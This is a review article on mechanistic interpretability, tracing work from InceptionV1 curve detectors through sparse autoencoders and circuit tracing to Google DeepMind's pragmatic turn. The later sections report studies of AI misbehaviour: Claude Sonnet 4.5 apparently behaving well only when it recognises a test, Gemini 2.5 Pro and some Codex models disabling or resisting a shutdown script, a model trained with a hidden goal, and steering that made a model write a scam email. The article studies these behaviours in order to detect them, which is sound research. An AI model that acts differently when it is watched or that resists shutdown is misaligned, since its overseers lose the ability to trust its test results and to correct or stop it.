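# Can opaque neural networks become understood? The mechanistic interpretability programme and its critics

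## Why trained networks are opaque, and the 2020 claim that they can be read

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that studies the internal parts of a trained neural network to work out how it computes its answers. Ordinary testing examines only inputs and outputs. The field took its present shape around 2020, when *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) argued that people could study the inside of an image-recognition network much as biologists study cells. Chris Olah later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, which built a research programme on the idea. Researchers still dispute whether the approach can succeed on the far larger networks behind today's chatbots. In 2025 and 2026 some of the field's best-known teams turned from complete understanding to nearer-term goals, while others argued that it was closer than it looked.

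### How training sets the weights

A neuron, in this context, is a small piece of arithmetic. It takes the numbers produced by the previous layer of neurons, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple function. One common function, the ReLU, turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones alone. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation:

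a = f(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b)

3Blue1Brown's *Gradient descent, how neural networks learn*, an online mathematics lesson, explains a small network that reads handwritten digits. The network takes in 784 pixel values, has two middle layers of 16 neurons each, and ends in ten neurons, one per digit. Its 13,002 weights and biases start out random, so its first answers are useless. The programmer then defines a measure of error by adding up the squared differences between the ten outputs and their correct values for each labelled image, and averaging these sums over tens of thousands of images. Calculus shows how to adjust each weight and bias slightly so that the error falls fastest. The computer makes these adjustments and repeats the process many times.

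No one ever writes a rule for recognising a 3. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

The trained digit network gets about 96% of new images right. Its designer had hoped that the first middle layer would pick out short edges and the next one loops and lines. But 3Blue1Brown's *Analyzing our neural network* shows that the first-layer weights look "almost random", and that the network confidently labels a square of random noise as a 5. All 13,002 numbers in the network could be inspected, but they explained very little. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) compares the situation to reverse engineering a compiled computer program, where all the instructions are available but someone still has to work out what each stored value stands for.

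Dario Amodei, another co-founder of Anthropic, made the same point to a general audience in 2025. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he borrowed Olah's phrase that AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers set the conditions for growth, as a gardener does, but the exact structure that results is hard to predict or explain. Anyone who looks inside finds "vast matrices of billions of numbers".

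Amodei's main worry was deception. If a model had learned to deceive people, its outward behaviour would be poor evidence of this, just as asking people whether they are terrorists is a poor way to find terrorists. Opacity also makes it hard to rule out "jailbreaks", which trick a model into giving up dangerous information, and it keeps AI out of uses such as mortgage assessment, where the law requires decisions to be explained. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and bet strongly that a full "MRI for AI" would arrive within five to ten years. These are the hopes of a chief advocate, whose company also meant to use interpretability to win business. Amodei acknowledged that powerful AI might come first, perhaps as early as 2026 or 2027.

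Some tools give a partial view of a network without explaining its computation. A layer of 500 neurons produces 500 numbers, called activations, for each input, so each input corresponds to a point in a 500-dimensional space. Each neuron is one axis of that space, and a direction is any fixed mixture of neurons. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these activations to detect one property. Barez and colleagues recount that many studies between 2016 and 2019 used probes to test whether a layer's activations contained information such as a sentence's length or grammar. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it.

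Steering goes further than this, because researchers add or subtract a direction in the activations and watch how the behaviour changes. When Anthropic did this with a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its Claude models, the model began bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations, so the direction did affect its behaviour. Neither kind of experiment shows how the network arrives at a direction or what later layers do with it. Olah's group wanted to answer those questions from the weights.

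### Three speculative claims

The group, mostly at OpenAI, chose InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories such as breeds of dog. According to Distill, the online journal that published the work, the network has around 10,000 neurons, which is a large number but small enough for a team to examine them one by one.

Olah and colleagues made three claims. The first was that features are the fundamental units of a neural network, and that people can rigorously study and understand them. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve or a floppy ear. It corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, often to a single neuron. The second claim was that weights connect features into circuits, which people can also understand. A circuit is a set of features and the weighted connections through which they carry out a computation. The circuits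 the group studied often had fewer than a dozen features. The third claim, which they called universality, was that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks.

Olah and colleagues called these claims speculative and compared them to three that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839: that they are the unit of structure in living things, that each is both a distinct entity and a building block, and that they form much as crystals do. Biologists kept the first two, but the third was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought a strong version of an idea was worth stating even at that risk. Their programme also depended less on universality than on the other claims. Without it, researchers could still study circuits, but would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that these stopped changing every year.

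Many researchers doubted even the claim about features. Some held that image networks respond mainly to texture, and that neurons that seem to detect objects actually detect something correlated with them. So the group needed an example that a sceptic could check.

### The curve detector

They picked a family of ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1. Each responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each prefers a different orientation. Researchers already generally accepted that networks contain edge detectors, but not that they contain detectors for ears or faces, so curve detectors were a useful intermediate case.

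InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, meaning that it applies the same small grid of weights at every position in an image. The connection from one neuron to another is therefore a grid, here five by five, with one weight for each relative position. The curve detectors draw mostly on simpler curve detectors in earlier layers. If k runs over those earlier detectors and (x, y) over the grid, the total that a curve detector computes before the ReLU is

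b + Σ wₖ(x, y) · aₖ(x, y)

The 25 weights connecting an earlier detector to a later one with the same orientation form a picture of the curve, with strong positive values along the arc and small negative or zero values around it. Each positive weight adds to the later detector's total when the earlier detector finds a short curve lying along the arc at that point, which the group calls a "tangent curve". When tangent curves appear all along the arc, the contributions add up and the later detector fires. Earlier detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same arc, so a curve bending the other way lowers the total. Across the family, the whole pattern of weights rotates with each detector's preferred orientation.

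Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons really do detect curves:

1. Starting from noise and repeatedly adjusting an image to raise the neuron's activation, a method called feature visualization, reliably produces a curve. Everything in the final image is there because it raised the activation, so the link is causal.
2. The photographs that excite the neuron most contain curves at the expected angle. Those that excite it moderately tend to contain flawed or tilted ones.
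3. Artificially drawn curves excite it too, while straight lines and sharp corners do not do so strongly.
4. When researchers rotate a photograph that excites one detector, its activation fades and the detector for the next orientation takes over.
5. The weights leading into the neuron amount to a sensible method for finding curves.
6. The later neurons that draw on it respond to things made of curves, such as circles and spirals.
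7. Researchers can set the weights by hand, following the method they believe they have found, and get neurons that behave much like the originals.

*Curve Detectors* (2020), a follow-up study by Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, tested one of the ten neurons closely. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly the neuron had fired on them. Strong activations were associated with curves. But the neuron rarely fires strongly, and images labelled as curves or imperfect curves accounted for 55% of its average output. The team attributed most of the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. Cammarata had looked at so many curves that he began to see afterimages, and when the team visualized which earlier neurons had driven the firing, they found faint curves in many of the "unrelated" images. This explanation is plausible, though a sceptic could object that the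 check relies on other neurons in the same network. The detectors were also fragile, since barely visible changes to a drawn curve could change the activation by several standard deviations.

The hand-built copy is the strongest of the seven arguments because it is the hardest to pass by accident. Someone who looks at pictures that excite a neuron can settle on the wrong description, and someone who reads weights can explain the large ones and ignore the rest. A copy fails if the explanation used to build it lacks an essential step. In the conference talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) asked, "How do we know we aren't fooling ourselves?" and offered the rebuild as one answer. A small Python program had filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending in curve detectors. Olah's other answer was to edit the network. Removing a detector for right-facing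 animal heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right, as one would expect from the group's account of that circuit.

*Curve Circuits* (2021), by Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, found that the hand-made neurons approximated the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. The comparison used drawn curves, which are easier material than photographs, and because the match was only approximate, the recipe may omit some details. Even so, this is much better evidence than a set of suggestive pictures. The team had expected to understand the ten neurons in a week but spent months on them, although they said that the basics had been clear at first glance.

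### Neurons with several meanings

Other neurons could not be explained this way. One in a later layer of InceptionV1, labelled 4e:55, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) had already described it and concluded that neurons were "not necessarily the right semantic units" for understanding a network. Feature visualization produces whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things, which is evidence against the neuron responding to some subtle visual property that cats and cars share. Neurons that respond to several unrelated inputs are called polysemantic.

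Neurons with several meanings cause the most trouble when someone tries to interpret the weights. If two neurons have one meaning each, a positive weight between them is easy to interpret. For example, it might show that wheels count as evidence for a car. If each neuron has five meanings, any of the five in the earlier neuron might matter to any of the five in the later one, so the same weight has to serve for 25 possible relationships. Nobody can tell from the weight alone whether it exists for the sake of one pairing, with the other 24 as side effects that other neurons cancel out.

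Olah and colleagues found a clue to why such neurons form by looking at how InceptionV1 handles cars. One middle layer has a clean car detector, which responds to windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. The next layer has no clean car detector, and the car feature is spread across a number of neurons that mostly detect dogs. The network combined cars and dogs after it had already separated them, which suggests that the mixing does not come from an inability to tell them apart.

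The group called this superposition, and suggested that it saves neurons. Cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place in a photograph, so their detectors can share neurons, and a later layer can still distinguish them by the overall pattern. Many features can share neurons this way because, although a space of n dimensions holds only n directions at right angles to each other, the number of directions almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. In 2020 superposition was still an inference from a few circuits, and the mathematical analysis followed two years later.

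If superposition is common, a neuron-by-neuron search will miss some features. Olah asked in the same talk whether there were "hidden features" that nobody sees because each is only a small part of many neurons. There were some even among the curve detectors, which had gaps in the orientations they covered. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, filled several of these gaps with a sparse autoencoder, a later tool for finding features spread across neurons. The 2020 group considered two remedies, both of which became research programmes. One was to "unfold" a trained network into one with cleaner features, and the other was to train networks that never mix their features.

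### How far the evidence reached

Olah and colleagues wrote that they had "only scratched the surface" of a single vision model. Their best cases came from its early layers, where circuits are short and test images are easy to draw. They had no results on language models. They called their own evidence for universality "anecdotal". Curve detectors and a few other low-level features had appeared in several image networks, including AlexNet and a residual network, but nobody had shown that the same weights connected the same features across several layers of different models. Olah also told the conference that some networks trained to play Atari games seemed largely to lack features worth finding.

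The readable circuits did not explain all of InceptionV1. Each neuron has a long tail of small weights that are impractical to examine, and Voss and colleagues said they did not know how much these weights mattered. In the Alignment Forum discussion of *Zoom In*, one reader feared that researchers would become very good at explaining 95% of a network's weights while something important, such as deception, stayed hidden in the other 5%. Another replied that anything so large was unlikely to end up there by chance, so the network would have to be actively concealing it. A third was less sure, since a relevant part of a computation might just be hard to unravel. One reply proposed rebuilding the 95% independently, leaving out the rest, and measuring how much performance drops. InceptionV1 was not understood well enough for that test in 2020, when, by Olah's count, the group understood about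 3,000 of its 10,000 neurons "quite well".

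## The case for reverse engineering: Anthropic's work from 2022 to 2025

Superposition made neurons hard to interpret. But if a network stores its features as overlapping directions, and only a few are active at any moment, it might be possible to recover those directions from the activations alone. A team at Anthropic that included Olah spent the next three years on this idea, starting with networks so small that the researchers already knew which features they should find.

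### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, made up artificial data whose features they chose themselves. Each feature was zero with some fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. A tiny network had to squeeze a long list of feature values, x, into a shorter list, h, and then recover the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

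Each column of the matrix W is the direction the network assigns to one feature. The first line adds up the directions of the active features, each scaled by its value. The second line measures how far h points along each direction, adds a bias, and sets negative results to zero.

Suppose there are three equally important and equally rare features, two dimensions and no bias. The best layout is an equilateral triangle, with the feature directions 120 degrees apart. Because the cosine of 120 degrees is −½, a feature with value 1 adds −½ to the reading of each of the others.

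| Features active at strength 1 | Readings before the ReLU | Readings after it |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The model reconstructs a feature perfectly when it is active alone, because the ReLU removes the interference. When two features are active together, it reconstructs each at half strength, and when three are active, they cancel out completely.

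The alternative to the triangle is to give two features a dimension each and ignore the third. Which arrangement has the lower error depends on how often features are active together. If each feature is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, the triangle has an average squared error of about 0.004, compared with 0.05 for ignoring a feature. If each is active half the time, the triangle does slightly worse, at 0.56 against 0.5.

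The trained networks followed the same logic. When every feature was always present, they represented only as many features as they had dimensions. As the features became rarer, the networks represented more of them, and five equally important features in two dimensions formed a regular pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never represented more features than they had dimensions. So superposition happens in at least some trained networks, for a reason we can calculate. Elhage and colleagues still thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", where researchers don't choose the features.

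### Learning a dictionary

The team tried to train language models without superposition. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) explains that they gave up because neurons still had several meanings even when they allowed only one to fire at a time.

They illustrated the reason with a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, A to D, each with its own correct next word. If the neuron fires only for A, the model gets A right and has to guess among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. The vaguer neuron wins. (This also means that a neuron with several meanings is not, by itself, proof of superposition.)

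So the team left the language model as it was and trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the model's activations. The autoencoder takes a list of activations x and works in two steps.

The encoder decides how active each feature is. Every feature i has its own weights wᵢ and bias bᵢ:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The decoder then tries to rebuild x by adding up feature directions dᵢ, each of length one, in those amounts:

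x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total activity of the features, weighted by λ. The penalty is needed because the dictionary has more directions than x has dimensions, so infinitely many combinations of them add up to the same x. It favours combinations in which most features are zero. Researchers don't specify the features in advance, but work out what each one means afterwards by looking at the text that activates it.

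The penalty makes the autoencoder's copy less accurate. For a single feature whose true strength is a, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = a − λ/2. The autoencoder therefore underestimates the strength of every feature, a fault known as shrinkage, and omits any feature weaker than λ/2. A larger λ gives shorter explanations but a worse copy. Researchers have no agreed way to balance the two, because they want an interpretable dictionary and the loss is only a proxy for that.

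### A one-layer language model

Bricken and colleagues tested the method on a small transformer, about the simplest language model that nobody understood. Transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, read text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. They alternate between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which are made of ordinary neurons and process the information at each token. This one had one layer of each kind, with 512 neurons in the MLP layer. The team trained autoencoders on eight billion samples of that layer's activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and studied one with 4,096 most closely.

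One of those features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Switching the feature off made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and switching it on raised the probability of Arabic characters. These effects matter as evidence because the autoencoder gets no information about what the rest of the model does with the activations, so it could not have learned to match the feature's effect on the output to the text that activates it.

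Someone studying neurons would have missed the feature. The team looked at the 20 texts that most activated each neuron and found only one Arabic example across all the neurons. The neuron with the most similar activity to the feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages. The team also trained a second model from a different random start, and its dictionary contained a very similar feature (correlation 0.91). This is stronger evidence for universality than the 2020 group had, although the two models shared a design and a dataset.

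The feature accounts for only part of how the model handles Arabic. It often fails to fire on the prefix "al-", where another Arabic feature fires instead.

Arabic script is also an easy case, since a computer can recognise it from the characters. To judge more typical features, Adam Jermyn, one of the researchers, rated a sample of features and neurons without knowing which were which. The examples came from the whole range of activation strengths, because many neurons appear to have one meaning if one looks only at the examples that activate them most strongly. The median score for neurons was 0, meaning that Jermyn could not even guess what they represented. For features it was 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The sample covered only 162 features and neurons, and Jermyn belonged to the team, but the gap is too large for either fact to explain. Dictionaries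 trained on a copy of the model with shuffled weights gave mostly features that responded to a single word or made little sense, so the structure found in the original model does not come from the text alone.

To measure how much of the layer the features captured, the team then replaced the MLP's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and checked how much worse the model's predictions became. On a scale where 0% means deleting the layer's activations and 100% means leaving them intact, the 4,096 features recovered 79% of the layer's contribution, and the largest dictionary recovered 94.5%.

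### Claude 3 Sonnet

A one-layer model learns very little, and the method might have failed on a large one. Eight months later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic was then selling. They trained three dictionaries on activations taken halfway through the model from the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token.

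| Dictionary size | Share of features that were dead |
|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% |

Almost two-thirds of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning that they never became active over ten million tokens. That left about 12 million working features. All three dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

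The features were more abstract than those of the small model. One fired on bugs in Python, C and Scheme code, on divisions by zero and on invalid inputs, but not on spelling mistakes in English. When Templeton and colleagues forced it to a high value, the model predicted an error message for correct code. When they forced it to a large negative value, the model responded to code with a real bug by giving the output that the corrected code would have produced.

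The Golden Gate Bridge direction was a feature from the largest dictionary. It responded to the bridge's name in several languages and to pictures of it, although the autoencoder had trained only on text. When researchers set the feature to ten times its highest natural value, the model described itself as the bridge. This is strong evidence about what the direction does, but weaker evidence about its role in ordinary use, because the value was far outside the normal range.

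Anthropic considered the most important features to be those connected with possible harms, including deception, power-seeking, flattery, biological weapons and scam emails. When the researchers turned up the scam email feature, the model wrote a fraudulent email that it normally refused to write. In another test, they asked the model to forget a word. A transformer cannot do this, but the model replied as if it had. A feature for internal conflict was active just before the reply, and when the researchers set it to twice its usual maximum, the model gave the word and explained that it could not forget it.

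This test is the closest the work came to catching a model saying something false, but it used only one prompt, chosen because it reliably produced a false answer. Templeton and colleagues wrote that they had not shown any feature to be useful for safety. A model trained on many stories about betrayal will have features for betrayal even if it never betrays anyone.

They did find one advantage of autoencoders over simpler tools. In a few cases they used the same handful of examples to build a direction by subtracting activations on examples without the concept from activations on examples with it. They could not interpret any of these directions from the text that activated them, and most of the directions failed to steer the model. The simpler tools might do better with more examples, and autoencoders did badly in later comparisons on practical tasks.

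The dictionaries were also far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended mostly on how often it appeared in the training text. The team estimated that capturing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with around a billion working features. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably "orders of magnitude short" of all the features, and that finding the rest with their current method would take much more computing power than training the model had.

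The number of features depends partly on the size of the dictionary, which makes it hard to say what a complete list would contain or what fraction of a model anyone has found. The smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven narrower ones. Information may also be present when a feature is missing, since the model could pick out New York City by combining "large non-capital city" with "in New York state".

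### From features to computation

The 2020 programme was also meant to identify circuits, which requires knowing how features connect, and a list of features does not show this. *Scaling Monosemanticity* hinted at why such a list would not be enough. When Claude 3 Sonnet had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, a feature for the Los Angeles Lakers was among the five that mattered most to the answer, but it ranked only 70th by activity.

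In 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing the connections between features, based on a relative of the autoencoder called a transcoder. An autoencoder copies the activations at one point in a model, whereas a transcoder learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input, using a few active features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) develops a version in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Replacing the MLP neurons with these features gives a "replacement model" that people can hope to read.

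To study one prompt, the researchers run it through the original model and make two adjustments to the replacement. They copy over the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, and hold them fixed. They also add an "error node" wherever the replacement differs from the original, containing exactly the missing amount. Once these are in place, the influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

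influence of s on t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

A feature fires when the influences on it add up to more than a threshold. An attribution graph shows all these influences as arrows, leading from the words of the prompt to the predicted token. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the less important parts of the graph. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and the behaviour explained by about a fifth. Researchers then group related features by hand.

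Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller commercial model, with a dictionary of 30 million features. When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". It might have memorised the connection between the two cities, or worked out the state first. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and the word "capital" activated features that promote saying the name of a capital. The Texas features and the capital features together promoted "Austin". The graph also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

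The graph describes the replacement model, so the team tested its prediction on the original. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. The researchers then replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is hard to explain unless the model uses an intermediate step for the state. It is also a much more specific result than making a model talk about a bridge, because the researchers changed one step in a computation and the remaining steps still worked correctly.

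The method sometimes surprised its users. Lindsey and colleagues thought the model wrote rhyming couplets by improvising until it reached the end of the line. They found instead that features for possible rhymes, such as "rabbit", were active before the second line began, and that changing them changed how the line ended. They saw such planning features in about half of the poems they examined.

These are the best cases, and Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the successes captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Attention is a large part of what the graphs miss. They show what information moved from one token to another, but not why, because the method holds the attention patterns fixed.

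### What the copy leaves out

The whole programme depends on the autoencoder's imperfect copy of the model's activations. Researchers can measure how much the copy's errors matter by substituting it for the real activations as the model runs. If the features captured everything important, the model would perform as well as before.

Scores like the 79% and 94.5% above use a network with a layer deleted as the baseline. Deleting part of a network can ruin it, and almost anything looks good next to a ruined model. Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, acknowledged in an online discussion in 2024 that the group reported this kind of score mostly for continuity with Anthropic's earlier work.

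A stricter test measures the damage in terms of training, by estimating how much less computing power would have produced a model that performs equally badly. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) described a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4, and OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* reported that the model, when its activations passed through the autoencoder, performed like one trained with roughly a tenth of the compute. OpenAI's autoencoder keeps a fixed number of the most active features instead of penalising activity, so shrinkage does not explain this loss.

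Conmy thought this measure was useful but resource-intensive, since it requires knowing how well a range of smaller models perform, so he saw it as a supplement to the older score. How alarming "a tenth" is also depends on the aim. A language model's loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a small rise in loss corresponds to a large cut in compute. That rise may matter little for explaining how a model handles Arabic or state capitals, but it matters more for safety, because the same small differences in loss separate a new model from its weaker predecessor, and the abilities that people worry about tend to appear in the new one.

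In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues ran a harder version of the test, in which features replace the MLP neurons throughout the model and errors build up from layer to layer. In an 18-layer research model, the best replacement picked the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy tokens by using only those that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The result is respectable for a model rebuilt from parts that people can label, but it falls well short of a complete explanation.

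The experiments on individual features still hold, because swapping Texas for California changed the output of the original model, with all its unexplained parts in place. The gap matters more for claims that something is absent. On any single prompt, the error nodes make the replacement model's output match the original's exactly by carrying over whatever the features failed to capture. Nobody can interpret these nodes, so an auditor who finds no sign of deception among the features can't rule out deception in the error nodes.

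## The case for lower ambitions: Nanda, other sceptics and Anthropic's change of priorities

Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, spent several years trying to explain more of how models work. He had worked under Olah at Anthropic and shared his hope of understanding models fully. By 2025 he had concluded that most researchers in the field would do more good by working on problems they could solve with a partial understanding.

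### Nanda's change of mind

In 2023 Nanda told the podcast AXRP that he held himself to an "extremely high standard", which was to know what algorithms a network runs. He thought the field was still working out the basic rules, and warned against being "too goal-directed when trying to do basic science". He expected the field's usefulness to depend on how far it got. In his view, it would be reasonably useful if a large team could search one system for signs of misalignment over two years, and better if researchers could tell within a day whether a system was deceptive.

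One reason for his optimism was a small network that he had taken apart himself. It did modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. By studying the weights, Nanda found that the network had arrived at a method based on Fourier transforms and trigonometry. In outline, it treats each number as an angle and uses identities such as

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

The right-hand side uses only the sine and cosine of each number separately, and full turns don't change the answer, as on a clock. The network learned this method without anyone programming it.

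In July 2025 Nanda told another podcast, 80,000 Hours, that he had gone from "idealistic ambition to optimistic pragmatism". He still thought the attempt at full understanding had been worth making, but it hadn't worked out well. He no longer expected anyone to understand a model so fully that the part left unexplained would be too small to hide deception. He doubted that any other method could guarantee a model wasn't deceptive either, and compared this to guaranteeing that a particular person will never betray you. He had once seen a low chance that interpretability would be an enormous deal, and now saw a high chance that it would be a "medium big deal". The host, Rob Wiblin, summed up the new hope as picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time, which should help if other safety methods fill the gaps.

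### Autoencoders against simpler tools

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda and seven colleagues published in December 2025, describes the results behind this change. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, at first trying to lower their reconstruction error for a given number of active features, but it was hard to tell how much a lower error mattered. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that inserting an autoencoder usually did even more damage than the tenfold loss of compute that OpenAI reported for GPT-4, perhaps as much as a hundredfold loss. Nanda replied that researchers "just don't know how to evaluate SAE quality", but guessed that autoencoders could still be useful.

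In a 2025 progress report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues then tested whether autoencoders help with the practical task of detecting harmful requests, such as those for hate speech or help with cybercrime. The requests came with jailbreaks, and the detector had to work on jailbreaks missing from its training data, because a detector that recognises only familiar ones is almost useless.

The simple option was a linear probe. It multiplies the activations x by a list of weights w, adds a constant c, and converts the total into a probability with a function σ:

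p = σ(w · x + c)

The alternative was a probe that reads the autoencoder's features fᵢ(x) and gives most of them no weight:

p = σ(Σ vᵢ fᵢ(x) + c)

The team had predicted that the feature probe would perform better on new jailbreaks, because a classifier that people can interpret should be more robust. It performed worse than the linear probe.

The autoencoder's imperfect copy may be part of the reason. The activations equal the autoencoder's reconstruction plus an error e, so the linear probe's score splits into

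w · x = w · b + Σ fᵢ(x) (w · dᵢ) + w · e

where b is the decoder's constant and dᵢ are the feature directions. The feature probe has no access to the last term. If some of the evidence of harm lies in the error, only the linear probe can use it.

Wiblin had read that the simple probes caught harmful intentions 99.9% of the time. Nanda said this was technically true but would impress people more than it should. The probes detected harmful requests, not harmful intentions in the model. They worked because a jailbroken model still represents the request as harmful, even though it doesn't refuse. People had also had years to attack refusals but little opportunity to attack the probes. And a small error rate matters a great deal when harmful requests are rare. If a probe misjudges one prompt in a thousand, and one prompt in ten thousand is harmful, a million prompts will contain 100 harmful ones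 and set off about 1,000 false alarms.

Other tasks gave similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which Nanda co-wrote, found that autoencoders at first looked promising for spotting misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but that simple methods could do about as well. The team warned in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to usefulness. At least one study, which Google DeepMind mentions, is a partial exception. In it, autoencoders were better at detecting personal information, although they did worse on English-only text.

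Autoencoders did much better at finding things nobody had been looking for. For example, they revealed that a model represents whether it knows facts about a person or thing. Nanda's favourite example was a contest at Anthropic, in which Sam Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal and several teams tried to discover it. Most succeeded, and a team with an autoencoder won. Its one member in New York finished before colleagues on the Pacific coast had started work. The win is limited evidence for autoencoders, because the teams also had a dataset that included some obviously suspicious training documents, and searching it by meaning also worked well.

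Nanda (2025) drew a practical rule from this in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given that December. Someone who already knows which concept to look for should use a probe or a steering direction, and someone who doesn't should try an autoencoder. This makes sense because an autoencoder learns without labelled examples, so it can't use prior knowledge of the target, but it can find concepts for which nobody would have thought to collect examples.

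### Claude in a test and Gemini at shutdown

When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well in them. A team led by Jack Lindsey compared the activations for a prompt along the lines of "you're in a test" with those for one like "you are talking to a real user". The difference between them gave a direction, v, which the team subtracted while the model ran, with a number α setting the strength:

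v = x(test) − x(real user)

x′ = x − αv

Misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Google DeepMind reports that autoencoders did no better than this simple direction, although researchers had hoped they would provide cleaner directions for such abstract concepts. In Anthropic's 2024 experiments, by contrast, most of the directions that Templeton and colleagues made by subtraction failed to steer Claude 3 Sonnet.

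The 8% is a rough estimate of how the model would behave outside a test. The subtraction removed only part of the model's awareness of being tested, so the true figure could be higher. It could also be lower, if the direction contained something that encouraged bad behaviour as well as the idea of a test. Google DeepMind doubts that this happened but considers it important to check. The experiment does show that the original 0% was unreliable, and the researchers found this out without knowing how the model recognised a test.

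Google DeepMind's own example needed even fewer tools. The team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems on a computer and told it that the machine would shut down if the model asked for the next problem. Gemini sometimes disabled the script that controlled the shutdown, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, but when the team read the model's written reasoning, they found that it was confused by conflicting instructions and sometimes put the maths first. When they added that shutdown took priority over everything else, Gemini always complied.

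Correctly predicting how a model will respond to a changed prompt is good evidence for an explanation of its behaviour, even if no one has looked at the activations. But the explanation may not extend to other models. The research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown after the same clarification. The method also depends on the model writing down the reasoning that matters.

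### What the pragmatists propose

Google DeepMind's team thinks that near-complete reverse engineering is far out of reach, that partial understanding is already useful for safety, and that the next researcher to join the field will probably achieve more by working on measurable safety problems. The word "pivot" makes this position sound broader than it is. The team says explicitly that ambitious work, as "one bet among several", is not useless and need not stop.

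The team's doubts about reverse engineering go beyond autoencoders. Features may overlap across layers as well as across neurons. Today's models write long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, so there is much more to explain than a single pass through the network. If researchers switch off one component, others may compensate, which hides what the first one did. Larger dictionaries also capture concepts that smaller ones had left as error, so the error isn't only noise. Networks designed to be easy to read are still too expensive to compete with the best models. None of this proves full understanding is impossible, and the team says it can't rule out success with more time.

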